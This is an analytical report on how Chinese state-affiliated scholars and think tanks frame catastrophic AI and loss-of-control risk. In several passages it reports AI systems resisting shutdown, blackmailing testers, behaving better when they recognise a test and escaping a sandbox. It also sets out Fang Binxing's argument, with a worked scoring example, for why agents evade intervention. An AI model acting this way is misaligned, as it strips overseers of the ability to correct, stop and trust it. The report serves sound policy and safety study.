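# How State-Affiliated Scholars in Different Countries Describe Catastrophic AI Risk

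## Who are state-affiliated scholars, and what do they mean by loss of control?

State-affiliated scholars are researchers who work at institutions that a government funds or directs, or whom a government appoints to a post or advisory role. Those who work on artificial intelligence draft standards, run public laboratories, teach at state universities and brief ministers. Governments rely on them to judge how dangerous the technology is.

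Officials rely on people whose judgement they trust because AI systems change from month to month, while evidence about their risks builds up slowly. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call this an "evidence dilemma" because officials may lock in rules that do not work if they act early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. The people they turn to work under different governments and in different languages, and have different things to lose.

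One risk these scholars have to judge is loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it. Western researchers were the first to raise the idea and the most vocal about it, but it has long since spread. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces it through Chinese regulation from 2024 to a July 2026 speech in which President Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control". It is unclear whether he and a Californian safety researcher would mean the same thing by that.

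### Degrees of affiliation

China has examples of every degree of state affiliation. Official organs are the closest, since they are part of the government. One is TC260, a committee that drafts many of China's technical standards for AI and sits under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's chief internet regulator. In September 2025, TC260 and China's computer emergency centre released a framework on AI risks. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that the framework's acknowledgments include universities, research laboratories and companies such as Alibaba. An official organ's text can therefore contain a good deal of academic opinion.

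Ministries also run think tanks, such as the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institution under China's industry ministry. Arcesati and Creemers, in *Chinese Assessments of AI*, reviewed one of its white papers alongside three other Chinese texts. In Creemers's reading, all four texts describe the new technology, diagnose its benefits and risks, and then prescribe how the authorities can steer it towards their existing objectives.

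Government laboratories mainly do technical work, though some also publish on policy. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* surveys Chinese organizations that do the work of an AI safety institute, a government-backed body that tests or studies the risks of advanced AI. It classes the Shanghai AI Laboratory as "government-backed". The laboratory runs safety evaluations, and in 2024 it also wrote a policy paper with a group of influential government advisers.

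Professors at public universities who hold advisory posts are less closely tied to the state. Gao Wen, a computer scientist and dean at Peking University, serves on several high-level science advisory bodies. According to *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024), he was then the only scientist to have led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership. Gao also directs a large AI laboratory, so he has more than one degree of affiliation, and the capacity in which he signed a given text is worth checking.

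The loosest form of state affiliation is a job at a state university. Huang Rihan, for example, teaches journalism and communication at the Central University for Nationalities in Beijing and has written on ChatGPT and national security. Arcesati and Creemers mention only his university post when they introduce him, but he could also have an unpublicized advisory role.

A scholar's distance from the state matters mostly because it shows how far a text commits anyone else. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) cites a rule from Alice Miller, a former CIA analyst of Chinese politics, that the authority of an official comment depends on the issuer's place in the institutional hierarchy. An editorial in the *People's Daily* represents the views of the party's Central Committee, whereas an article under a scholar's own name has no such backing. Foreign journalists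 often miss this. The Guardian once ran a headline about China taking Taiwan by force based on an editorial in the *Global Times*, a commercial paper that Miller did not consider authoritative at all.

Scholars with little authority can still have influence, however. Sheehan points out that academics, rather than technology executives, tend to fill the Chinese government's advisory bodies. A paper by Gao is good evidence of which ideas Chinese officials have heard, but a TC260 framework is better evidence of the ones they have accepted.

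The same scale applies outside China, though some cases are hard to place on it. RAND, an American research organisation, does much of its work for US government agencies. Yet Wang (2025) discloses that a private philanthropist's gift, other donations and RAND's own income paid for the RAND study *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party*. State affiliation can therefore vary between documents from the same organisation.

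The *International AI Safety Report* is an even odder case. The British Crown owns it, and staff of the UK AI Security Institute serve in its secretariat. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel, including China, India, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and the EU; the United States is not listed. But the panel gave only technical feedback, the writers had full discretion, and a disclaimer separates the contents from the views of any supporting government. A nominee's name in the report therefore shows little more than that a government wanted a seat on the panel.

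### What counts as loss of control

Experts have not settled on a definition of loss of control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, looked for one that policymakers could use and concluded in *The Loss of Control Playbook* that none existed. They found disagreement over how intelligent the AI has to be, whether "control" means more than "oversight", and whether people can recover from the loss.

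The last point, whether control can be regained, matters most for policy, and even official definitions differ on it. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* required that there be "no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 edition, quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, as reproduced in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), sets no such condition and covers risks from people losing the ability "to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix and colleagues also cite a bill by US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, and a statement that Chinese and Western experts signed in Shanghai in 2025.

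| Text | What has to happen | Must control be hard to regain? | Must the stakes be catastrophic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 | AI operates outside anyone's control | Yes, no clear path back | Not specified |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | AI operates outside anyone's control | Yes, extremely costly or impossible | Not specified |
| EU Code of Practice | People cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | No | Not specified |
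| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | AI breaks instructions, exceeds its intended scope or subverts oversight, among other triggers | No | No, for most triggers |
| Shanghai statement, 2025 | AI operates outside anyone's control | Not specified | Yes, catastrophic and existential |

In August 2026 a model from the Chinese company Moonshot got around a sandbox, a sealed testing environment, at the UK AI Security Institute. That looks like loss of control under the Senate bill's definition, since the system went beyond the scope its operators intended, but not under either edition of the Safety Report, provided the testers could still switch the model off. Because the definitions differ, two people may agree on every fact even if one says loss of control "has already happened" and the other calls it a remote possibility.

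Stix and colleagues propose sorting cases by severity (how many people an event harms, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop). They plotted 12 scenarios from the literature and identified three bands. "Deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and can be contained, but only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as harm can be, with human extinction as the standard example. The bands are rough because the plot uses economic damage as a proxy for both severity and persistence, on scales the researchers call arbitrary. The threshold for a serious event comes from an American government assessment of national risks, and another country might well set it elsewhere.

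According to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), earlier writers such as Stuart Russell treated loss of control as a threshold. In their view, a sufficiently capable system either stays under human control or does not, and if it does not, humanity's existence is at stake. Recent work treats loss of control as a matter of degree, so the term can now cover a very wide range of events. Read literally, it includes a chatbot getting past a single guardrail. One practitioner quoted in the study called the term "poorly defined to date".

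Loss of control can also be active or passive. In the active version, AI systems work to undermine human control. In the passive version, which *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes, people hand important decisions to AI because competitors are doing so or because they trust its judgement. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) goes further and argues that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it, if AI disrupts society badly enough. An off switch is a plausible answer to the active version, but it would do little about the passive one because nobody would want to use it.

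### Self-improvement, explosion and singularity

Five other terms appear alongside loss of control, and writers often conflate them. Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. An intelligence explosion is the rapid rise in capability that this process is said to produce. The singularity is the supposed point after which humans can no longer predict how machine intelligence will advance. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence is AI whose ability is far above the human level.

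Whether AI systems can improve themselves and how fast they would do it are separate questions. Suppose an AI system takes 12 months to build a better successor, the successor takes 6 months to build the next, and each later generation halves the time again. The total is 12 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …), which never exceeds 24 months, however many generations there are. That is an explosion, and month 24 is a singularity in the mathematical sense, the point where the formula stops giving a finite answer. Now suppose the easy discoveries run out, so each generation takes a quarter longer than the one before. The first takes 12 months, the second 15, and the third almost 19. The systems still improve themselves, but there is no explosion. Which case is closer to reality depends on how much chips, energy and slow experiments hold the process back. Bengio and colleagues write that by 2030 progress might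 stall, continue at its present rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI speeds up AI research.

None of this entails loss of control. People could in principle steer a very fast process, and they could also lose control of systems that never improve themselves. Gao Wen and his co-authors argued for a link in a 2021 paper. As Sheehan summarises it, an AGI able to improve itself recursively could set off an intelligence explosion and far surpass human cognitive abilities, and without sufficient countermeasures the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". A critic may accept the self-improvement but doubt that it would lead to an explosion, or accept both but doubt that catastrophe would be inevitable without countermeasures.

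"Catastrophic" and "existential" describe the size of the harm. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm, though writers differ on how large. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* counts as existential some futures in which people survive but remain permanently marginal. Writers don't always keep the two terms separate. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote an explainer for the Chinese framework of 2025 that, in Sheehan and Singer's translation, includes the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction among "existential risks." Such weapons could kill enormous numbers of people without threatening the survival of the species, so by the stricter usage, most of what he had in mind there is catastrophic.

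### Framing

Two scholars can work from the same definitions and facts and still write very different articles. Communication researchers explain such differences with the idea of framing. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) gives the standard account, in which a frame picks out some aspects of reality and makes them more noticeable. In doing so, it can define a problem, diagnose its cause, make a moral judgement and suggest a remedy. Entman's example is American news during the Cold War, which treated certain foreign civil wars as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral offence and US support for the other side as the remedy.

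Wording alone can greatly change people's choices. Entman retells an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving none. With this wording, 72 per cent chose the certain option. Only 22 per cent chose it in another group, which was told that 400 people would die under the first programme and that the second carried a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths.

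Two Chinese texts on AI illustrate Entman's scheme. In Gao's paper, the problem is a machine that outgrows human control, the cause is recursive self-improvement, and the remedy is technical countermeasures. Gao blames no one, so the frame contains little moral judgement, but Entman did not expect every frame to perform all four functions. Huang Rihan and Yao Haolong co-wrote a text about ChatGPT. Arcesati and Creemers summarise its problem as a world of AI "haves and have-nots" and Western manipulation of public opinion. The cause is America's use of its lead in AI to maintain its hegemony, and the word "hegemony" itself expresses the moral judgement. The remedy is for China to set up regional organisations that share models, data and infrastructure with other countries.

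Both texts warn about advanced AI, but a government that heeded the first would fund safety research, while one that heeded the second would build alliances and data centres. Entman also held that what a frame omits can guide an audience as much as what it includes. Both reviewers leave AI that escapes human control out of their accounts of what worried Huang and Yao.

### The Chinese vocabulary

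Chinese texts pose a particular difficulty because their key terms do not match the English ones exactly. The most difficult is *anquan* (安全), which means both "safety" and "security". TC260 used "security" in the English title of its 2023 draft standard for generative AI. Translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology instead published it as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), because they judged that the text mainly concerns accidents and unforeseen problems rather than deliberate sabotage.

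Even "safety" may mislead an English reader, because in Chinese standards it also covers political content. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, examined the version of the standard that the regulator issued in 2025. It lists 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it monthly. A body involved in drafting the standard helped write a set of sample questions that treats Taiwan's democratisation as a threat to national unity. According to the translators' note to the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology*, a draft national standard on the same subject, that draft also deals primarily with content the Communist Party objects to.

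Colville concludes that foreigners who see Chinese and Western ideas of AI safety converging should be more careful, and he names Sheehan among the optimists. But Sheehan bases his case on the context in which the word *anquan* appears. In July 2024, party leaders called for oversight of AI *anquan* alongside food and drug safety, disaster relief and biosecurity, and mentioned AI-generated content in a different section. Sheehan inferred that they had large-scale threats to public safety in mind, though not which ones. His approach seems right, because *anquan* is ambiguous on its own and the context often clarifies its meaning.

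*Shikong* (失控) means loss of control. It is an ordinary word that can also describe a skidding car, and it does not specify who has lost control of what. The 2025 framework warns of AI escaping its makers, but also of "loss of control" over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which terrorists could get from a chatbot. Guidelines of May 2026 on AI agents list "operational loss of control" beside data poisoning and software vulnerabilities, which sounds more like an engineering fault than the end of human rule. "Control" can also be political. Sheehan judged that when party leaders spoke for years of keeping AI "controllable", they mostly meant national security and sovereign control over the technology. By 2025, Sheehan and Singer were describing a fear that AI could escape human control "and therefore the party's".

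*Qidian* (奇点) is easy to translate as "singularity", since Chinese mathematicians and physicists use the same word, but *zhineng baofa* (智能爆发) is ambiguous. *Zhineng* means "intelligence", and *baofa* means to erupt or break out, as a volcano or an epidemic does. A translator can render the phrase as "intelligence explosion", which implies recursive self-improvement, or as the looser "intelligence burst", which may mean only a boom in clever products. Chinese has another word for a literal explosion, *baozha*, so a writer who chose *baofa* may have meant the weaker sense. Readers can tell that the writer meant the stronger sense only if the surrounding text describes the mechanism.

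### Reading public statements

Published statements are also filtered. According to Wang, the Chinese Communist Party lets members dispute ideas in internal channels, but in the open press, propaganda organs police the text and leaders present the positions they have ostensibly agreed on. A vice president of the Central Party School wrote in 2018 that internal publication was the most important way for the school's scholars to advise on decisions. Foreigners may therefore have no access to the frankest Chinese advice on AI.

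Officials also repeat their leaders' set phrases word for word to display loyalty, a practice called *biaotai*. In 2021 an expert committee of China's science ministry called for AI to remain "always under human control", and Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative adopted almost the same words in October 2023. A scholar who writes the sentence now may therefore only be agreeing with the president, whereas a scholar who wrote it in 2021 was taking a position.

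State-affiliated scientists still disagree in public about AGI. At a Shanghai conference in July 2024, Gao called it a distant possibility, while Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, and Bowen Zhou, the head of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, argued that research should urgently shift towards safety. They would not have disagreed so openly at a national event if the party had already settled the question.

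Funding also influences what scholars write, though less visibly. Wang notes that the Chinese government often commissions research to develop a new concept or work out its policy implications, so a sudden increase in papers on one phrase may reflect a call for proposals rather than a change in scholars' views. Western scholars have sponsors too, and a disclosure like RAND's at least lets readers take the funding into account.

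A warning given in English at an international summit could be diplomacy. Sheehan and Singer considered whether the 2025 framework was meant for foreign audiences and found evidence both ways. It came with an official English translation, but its launch was at a domestic cybersecurity event rather than at the United Nations a week later, and the first version had already led to Chinese standards. They concluded that it was aimed mainly at a domestic audience. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a collection of expert statements, draws largely on Chinese-language sources, many of them speeches to exclusively Chinese audiences that nobody promoted abroad. Such statements are hard to dismiss as a show for foreigners, though a speaker in Beijing also has domestic listeners to please.

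Silence about loss of control is the hardest evidence to interpret. A scholar who never mentions it may think it far-fetched, consider it outside their field, be waiting for the leadership to speak, or have discussed it only in an internal memo. Wang offers a partial test: when the party expects everyone to repeat a phrase, leaving it out can point to a dispute. Where no such phrase exists, we can infer almost nothing from silence. The Asan Forum's *Deciphering China’s Intentions* recommends comparing documents with two other kinds of open evidence, the resources a state builds up and its record of conduct. For example, if a laboratory publishes no warnings about runaway AI but pays a team to test whether its models can escape, the testing suggests that it takes the risk seriously.

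## What do Chinese state-affiliated scholars say about loss of control?

Chinese state-affiliated scholars publicly disagree about loss of control. Between November 2025 and July 2026, a professor told a forum in Beijing that AI could cause human extinction, a ministry think tank ranked loss of control below data leaks from chatbots, and a computer scientist wrote in a Communist Party journal that panic about machines replacing people came from not understanding the technology.

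*Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, found no established definition of AI loss of control in Chinese literature. It instead used the ordinary meaning of *shikong* (loss of control), which covers both a thing that stops following its rules or people's wishes and people who can no longer operate or manage it.

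Zhang Bo, a Tsinghua professor who helped found the AI field in China, told a conference in 2022 that "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary", according to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* He was talking about how hard neural networks are to control. Zhang is also chief scientist of a company that sells safeguards for AI systems, so he has some commercial reason to stress the problem.

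### Zeng Yi: extinction is possible

The Chinese government nominated Zeng Yi, an AI researcher, to the advisory panel of the *International AI Safety Report*, according to the contributor list in *国际人工智能安全报告* (Bengio, 2025), the Chinese summary of the 2025 edition. In January 2026 he worked at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the country's main state research academy. By July he held a chair at Renmin University in Beijing. He ran the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance throughout.

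On 9 January 2026 the *People's Daily* printed *为何全球关注超级人工智能* by 彭 and 曾 (2026), a conversation between Peng Fei and Zeng about why the world was paying attention to superintelligence. It was not an editorial, but Peng asked the questions as one of the paper's own commentators.

China Daily later published English excerpts in *Superintelligence development* (2026). In them, Zeng calls AGI an information-processing tool but describes superintelligence as something like a living being, with its own consciousness and thoughts that people often could not follow. He says that if its goals differed even slightly from human values, its abilities would magnify the difference, possibly into a catastrophe.

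Zeng also doubts that today's main safety method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, would work with superintelligence. In this method, people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. He expects it to fail, perhaps because people cannot rate reasoning they do not understand. He thinks a superintelligence would ideally develop empathy and altruism by itself, and he would rather humanity slowed down until someone knows how to bring that about.

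The excerpts refer to "catastrophic consequences" and an "irreversible and perilous situation" but do not use the word "extinction". Zeng used it six months later, on 4 July 2026, at the World Peace Forum in Beijing. *曾毅：AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026), a report by the Shanghai news site Guancha (观察者网), quotes him as saying that the risk of AI replacing humans and causing their extinction has been there all along, because people have not yet found a way to stop AI from exploiting human weaknesses. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a survey by MIRI, an American research institute that campaigns against building superintelligence, quotes him in English saying much the same thing.

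Zeng warned about what could happen but gave no probability. An AI could exploit human weaknesses to defraud or manipulate people on a vast scale without killing everyone, and in the Guancha report he doesn't explain how that exploitation would lead to everyone's death.

He also argued at the forum that people should never let AI make decisions for them, because nobody will ever build an AI that is mathematically guaranteed to be safe. That argument goes too far, since people already let pilots and surgeons make decisions for them without such a guarantee. The lack of a proof is a good reason to limit what an AI may decide and to keep its decisions reversible, but a weaker reason never to delegate anything.

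He was more convincing about responsibility. He said that if people want to give up their own responsibility, the moment for loss of control has arrived. This passive version of the risk doesn't require a machine to rebel, and it fits the AI agents already on sale better than his description of a conscious superintelligence does.

In his January appearance, Zeng wanted a superintelligence to have its own morality, which is hard to reconcile with his view in July that AI should remain a tool that assists people and never decides for them. He may have meant future systems in January and present ones in July. But he also wants people to be able to control every AI system, and a superintelligence with its own moral judgement might refuse an order.

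### Fang Binxing: danger without consciousness

Anyone who doubts that machines can be conscious might dismiss much of Zeng's January argument. The 2021 paper by Gao Wen and Huang Tiejun, who now chairs the state-backed Beijing Academy of AI, has the same weakness because it lists "uncontrollability of consciousness" among the sources of danger from AGI. Fang Binxing's argument doesn't depend on machines being conscious.

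Fang is a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering and a professor at Guangzhou University. He is known for his work in network security, and foreign journalists often call him the father of China's Great Firewall. On 20 November 2026 he spoke at the annual conference of China's learned society for language computing. *如何给智能体划边界？* (肖, 2026), published by the state news site Guangming Online, reports the talk.

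Fang accepts that nobody has evidence of self-awareness or feelings in AI. He worries instead about agents, AI systems that plan and act for themselves in pursuit of a goal. People give an agent constraints as well as a goal. Fang argues that once the goal outweighs the constraints, the agent will treat human intervention as an obstacle to its task and begin to evade or resist it. It may then exceed its permissions, manipulate people or seize resources. Such an agent has not malfunctioned, because it is doing what its training rewarded.

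For example, suppose an agent that maximises points gets 10 for finishing a task and loses 4 for avoiding a shutdown. Avoiding the shutdown nets 6 points and accepting it nets none, so the agent will avoid it. If the penalty rises to 12, the agent will accept the shutdown. But if training catches only 30 per cent of violations, the expected penalty falls to 12 × 0.3 = 3.6 points, and the agent will avoid the shutdown again.

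Fang's conclusion therefore follows for any agent that weighs goals and constraints on a single scale. Experiments are needed to find out whether real models behave like that, and how often. Fang cited cases of agents that exceeded their permissions or blackmailed people in tests. CAICT's January 2026 report on governing AI safety, *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, gives figures for some 2025 models. When the research group Palisade told OpenAI's o3 to allow itself to be shut down, o3 still refused in 7 of 100 runs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 84 per cent of runs of a scenario in which it was about to be shut down.

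These results support a more modest claim than Fang's, that an agent *may* treat intervention as an obstacle, depending on the model and the situation. If o3 refused 7 times, it complied 93 times. The blackmail figure comes from a scenario built to provoke such behaviour, so it is weak evidence about ordinary use. But CAICT also cites research in which advanced models behaved more safely when they recognised a test, so laboratory rates could be too low as well as too high.

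Fang traces the problem to reinforcement learning. He says traditional training uses a loss function to keep a model to a standard process, while reinforcement learning weakens the constraints by rewarding the best result. He is partly right, because a model trained on a final score can reach it in ways its developers never imagined, whereas a model that imitates examples is corrected at each step. But he overstates the contrast. Developers can also reward good steps in reinforcement learning, and a model that only imitates people can learn deceit from what they have written.

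His remedy is a set of "four no's". AI may plan for itself but not rewrite its ultimate goals, improve itself but not approve its own upgrades, use resources but not set up a self-sustaining loop of expansion, and call on software tools but not widen its own permissions.

These rules fit his diagnosis because each leaves the agent an ability but keeps final authority with people. If a constraint inside the agent can be outweighed, the obvious alternative is one outside it. Some of the rules are much easier to enforce than others. Limiting permissions is routine in computer security, but protecting an agent's ultimate goals is much harder because they emerge in training and nobody can reliably identify them. An agent that learned the wrong goal in training could also pursue it for a long time without breaking any of the four rules.

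Fang calls the problem "derived" (*yansheng*) safety. According to DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments published at Stanford University, Xi Jinping distinguished "inherent" from *yansheng* risks in his speech of July 2026. Xi was not necessarily referring to runaway agents, because his phrase fits both Fang's usage and that of CAICT's January report. The report puts models that refuse to shut down under *inherent* safety and uses *yansheng* for the effects of AI on society, such as emotional dependence on chatbots and biased hiring.

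### Zheng Nanning: self-improvement could outrun control

Zheng Nanning, an engineer and former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025. That July he gave a keynote at China's most prominent AI event, the World AI Conference in Shanghai. *Special Edition* (2025), a conference report by the Beijing-based AI safety organisation Concordia AI, summarises the keynote.

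Zheng argued that AI was already showing a capacity for self-improvement. Once it took charge of its own training, he wrote, it would develop faster and could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He added that companies or countries that rushed to deploy AI might gain a temporary strategic advantage, but would probably weaken human oversight and their ability to explain what their systems were doing.

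Unlike Gao and his co-authors, Zheng did not say that catastrophe would follow. His claim about forecasts is easier to defend than his claim about control. People can keep control of a system they cannot predict, but they need a way to stop it and enough time to do so. A chess club, for example, can control a computer that none of its members can beat.

Fang's rule against AI approving its own upgrades would require a person to approve each new generation, but faster self-improvement would leave less time for review. If the first generation takes 12 months to develop and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the tenth takes about 17 hours. The reviewer would have to check a new system in less than a day or delay development while rivals who skipped the check moved ahead. Under those conditions, approval could easily become a formality.

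Only one of Zheng's slides dealt with safety and governance, and Concordia AI knew of no earlier public comments from him on such risks. His warning matters mostly because his listeners have included the Politburo, which he addressed in April. It is not known whether he gave the Politburo the same warning.

Huang Tiejun has long expected machines to improve themselves. In 2015 he wrote that recursive self-improvement could help a "superbrain" surpass people. He was hopeful about the result but acknowledged that it might bring "angels or devils". In 2023 he signed an international open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In 2025 he argued that nobody should blunt a spear because it is too sharp, and that the answer was a stronger shield. His academy has produced rather little safety research, so its budget does not seem to reflect either position.

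### CAICT: real but not urgent

On 24 November 2025, the ministry think tank CAICT published a 58-page report on AI safety that ranks risks by how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology is. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* sets out the results.

| Priority | Severity | Likelihood | Technological maturity | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | Risk already appears in current systems | None given |
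| Medium | Relatively low | High | High | Data leaks from chatbot services in certain industries |
| Medium-low | Very high | Low in the near term | Low | AGI-related self-awareness and loss of control |
| Low | Limited in some cases | Not specified | Proof of concept in some cases | Applications in emerging fields |

Loss of control ranks third in the table despite having the highest severity, because it scores low on likelihood and maturity. Concordia AI's summary gives only verbal grades, but invented scores from 1 to 5 can illustrate the ranking. If a chatbot leak scored 2 for severity, 5 for likelihood and 5 for maturity, its total would be 12. Loss of control, with scores of 5, 1 and 1, would total 7.

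Suppose new evidence raises the likelihood score for loss of control from 1 to 5. The total is then 11, still one point below the leak, because the maturity score is still low. In practice the two scores would mostly move together. CAICT thinks loss of control is unlikely largely because the technology for it is immature, so the method counts nearly the same fact twice. When the technology matures, both scores will rise, and loss of control could move quickly from medium-low to the top of the list, since CAICT describes a severe and likely risk that already appears in current systems as a high priority.

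A five-point scale also hides how bad the worst outcomes are. Suppose a leak would do one unit of harm and has a 50 per cent chance of happening in a given year, so its expected harm is half a unit. Suppose a serious loss of control would do 10,000 units. A planner who multiplied harm by probability would rank loss of control below the leak only if they put its yearly probability at less than 1 in 20,000.

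CAICT reasonably replies that nobody knows the probability. In its January report, it concedes that companies can hardly calculate the chance of events such as the use of AI in biological or chemical weapons. A ministry that multiplied a guess by an enormous number could justify any spending. But CAICT can measure nearer risks. It tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI, and found that non-experts could get working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts when they asked in plain language. It rated two of the models high-risk and nine medium-risk.

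Ranking risks by what can be counted is sensible for harms that a regulator can repair afterwards, but it works badly for a harm that may be permanent, because the evidence that would raise its priority could be the disaster itself. CAICT partly allows for this by recommending long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control.

CAICT has since begun to do some of that. Its January 2026 report describes the shutdown and blackmail tests. In February it added self-awareness, deception and loss of control to its safety tests for AI models, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Such tests could supply the frequencies that the ranking lacked if CAICT keeps running them, but it has lost interest before. *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, an issue of political scientist Jeffrey Ding's translation newsletter ChinAI, reports that the first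 version of the tests, in April 2024, covered "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", whereas the update for early 2025 reported only on hallucination, the tendency to make things up.

Other testers' findings give CAICT some reason to reconsider its low ranking of loss of control. In May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that, in its own monitoring of leading models, safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. This does not show that a disaster has become likely, but it weakens the case for waiting, because CAICT's low ranking is safe only if precautions keep up with the models.

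*面向安全治理的大语言模型风险分析与应对策略研究* (贾, 张 and colleagues, 2026), which Fang co-wrote, also ranks the risks of language models as high, medium or low. It uses an adapted version of DREAD, a scoring method from software security. The original DREAD gives a flaw more points if an attacker can easily reproduce it, so a loss of control that has never happened would score low on that criterion, however bad it might be.

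### Yang Jianlei: AI is a tool of production

Zeng, Fang, Zheng and CAICT treat loss of control as a real risk, but Yang Jianlei thinks the talk of machines replacing humans rests on a misunderstanding. His essay opens a feature in the party theory journal *Hongqi Wengao* (红旗文稿), *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* ("As AI Grows Stronger, What Do We Need More Of?", 2026). Yang makes a Marxist argument, but he is a professor of computer science at Beihang University in Beijing, not a party theorist.

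He first describes a large model as a system of statistical modelling that compresses huge amounts of data, extracts regularities from them and uses these to make predictions. He says it imitates intelligent behaviour but has no independent consciousness, value judgements or moral responsibility. He then turns to historical materialism, the Marxist theory that a society's tools and labour shape its institutions. In that theory, the tools of production are a measure of how far a society's productive forces have developed. He describes AI as the newest such tool and says its purpose is to free people from dull and dangerous work.

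On this view, it is a mistake to treat AI as a quasi-subject, something with a will that might oppose ours. Yang worries that this mistake could lead to "strategic misjudgment". He focuses on economic dangers: China's dependence on foreign chips for training, the dominance of foreign software frameworks, and a habit of following other countries' breakthroughs instead of making its own.

Fang's argument is the best answer to Yang's. Fang accepts that AI has no consciousness but still concludes that an AI agent could resist its operators. Yang's own text makes this harder to rule out, because he writes that machines are evolving from passive tools into "active collaborative agents" that perceive and decide. Calling AI a tool of production describes its purpose and its place in the economy but doesn't establish whether it will follow instructions. Yang seems to leave some room for doubt, since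 he also calls for risk monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep the technology controllable.

Party theorists make a similar case with more confidence. Cowhig (2026) translates an essay by Wang Weiguang, a Marxist philosopher whom Cowhig identifies as president of the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. Wang thinks AI can greatly surpass human thought in many activities but can hardly replace it altogether, because human thinking grows out of social life and practice. He concludes that humanity can create AI and "will surely also be capable of controlling it".

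The second half of that sentence does not follow from the first. Marx held that people under capitalism are ruled by things they have made, so a Marxist has less reason than most to assume that people will stay in control of what they make. Wang Xiaowei, whose essay follows Yang's in the *Hongqi Wengao* feature, draws on this part of the Marxist tradition. He argues that people are handing over their judgement to AI before they have examined the risks, and that society must not let machines, as instruments of capital, dominate people. His worry is close to the one Zeng Yi raised at the World Peace Forum about people giving up their responsibility.

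Other scholars reject the idea that AI is simply a better tool. In *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析* (杨, 2025), published in the leading Chinese journal *Social Sciences in China*, the Fudan University philosopher Yang Qingfeng argues that the path from today's narrow AI to superintelligence is discontinuous, and that one break comes when AI turns from a tool into an agent. There are pessimists even at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials. Weng Chunlu, a doctoral student there, compares the danger from AI to the Chernobyl nuclear accident in *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (翁, 2025) and calls for safety thresholds and worst-case plans. A national social science grant on security law funded his work. Weng has much less standing than Wang Weiguang, but his article shows that scholars at a party institution can hold either view.

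### Lawyers and security analysts

Lawyers mostly take the technical claim from scientists and ask who should have the power to act on it. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research academy, cites AI scientists' warnings that superintelligence could threaten human survival, and wants the central government to have legal authority to suspend such systems. He took a more restrained position in a late 2025 *Science* article with Zhang Linghan, who led the drafting of a rival model AI law, and co-authors from companies including Alibaba and DeepSeek. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, they wrote of "extreme risks" from people misusing open-source models and recommended "a more cautious approach" to the most capable ones. The difference may be because company lawyers can more easily endorse warnings about misuse than warnings about machines escaping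 control.

Security analysts also warn about rivalry between states. Li Yan directs research on technology and cyber security at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading national-security think tank. In an interview covered in the same newsletter, she named two global dangers: people could lose control of advanced AI that teaches itself, and great powers unsure of each other's technology could misjudge one another and end up in confrontation. She blamed Washington for much of the tension, accusing it of treating China's rise as a "tech war" and of deregulating at home while building a small bloc of allies abroad.

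The two dangers she describes make each other worse, although Concordia AI does not report her as saying so. A government that fears falling behind has a reason to deploy systems before it understands them, which is the haste Zheng warned about. But Li blames US policy, while Zheng spoke of companies and countries in general, so an American official could accept Zheng's version without conceding anything about US policy.

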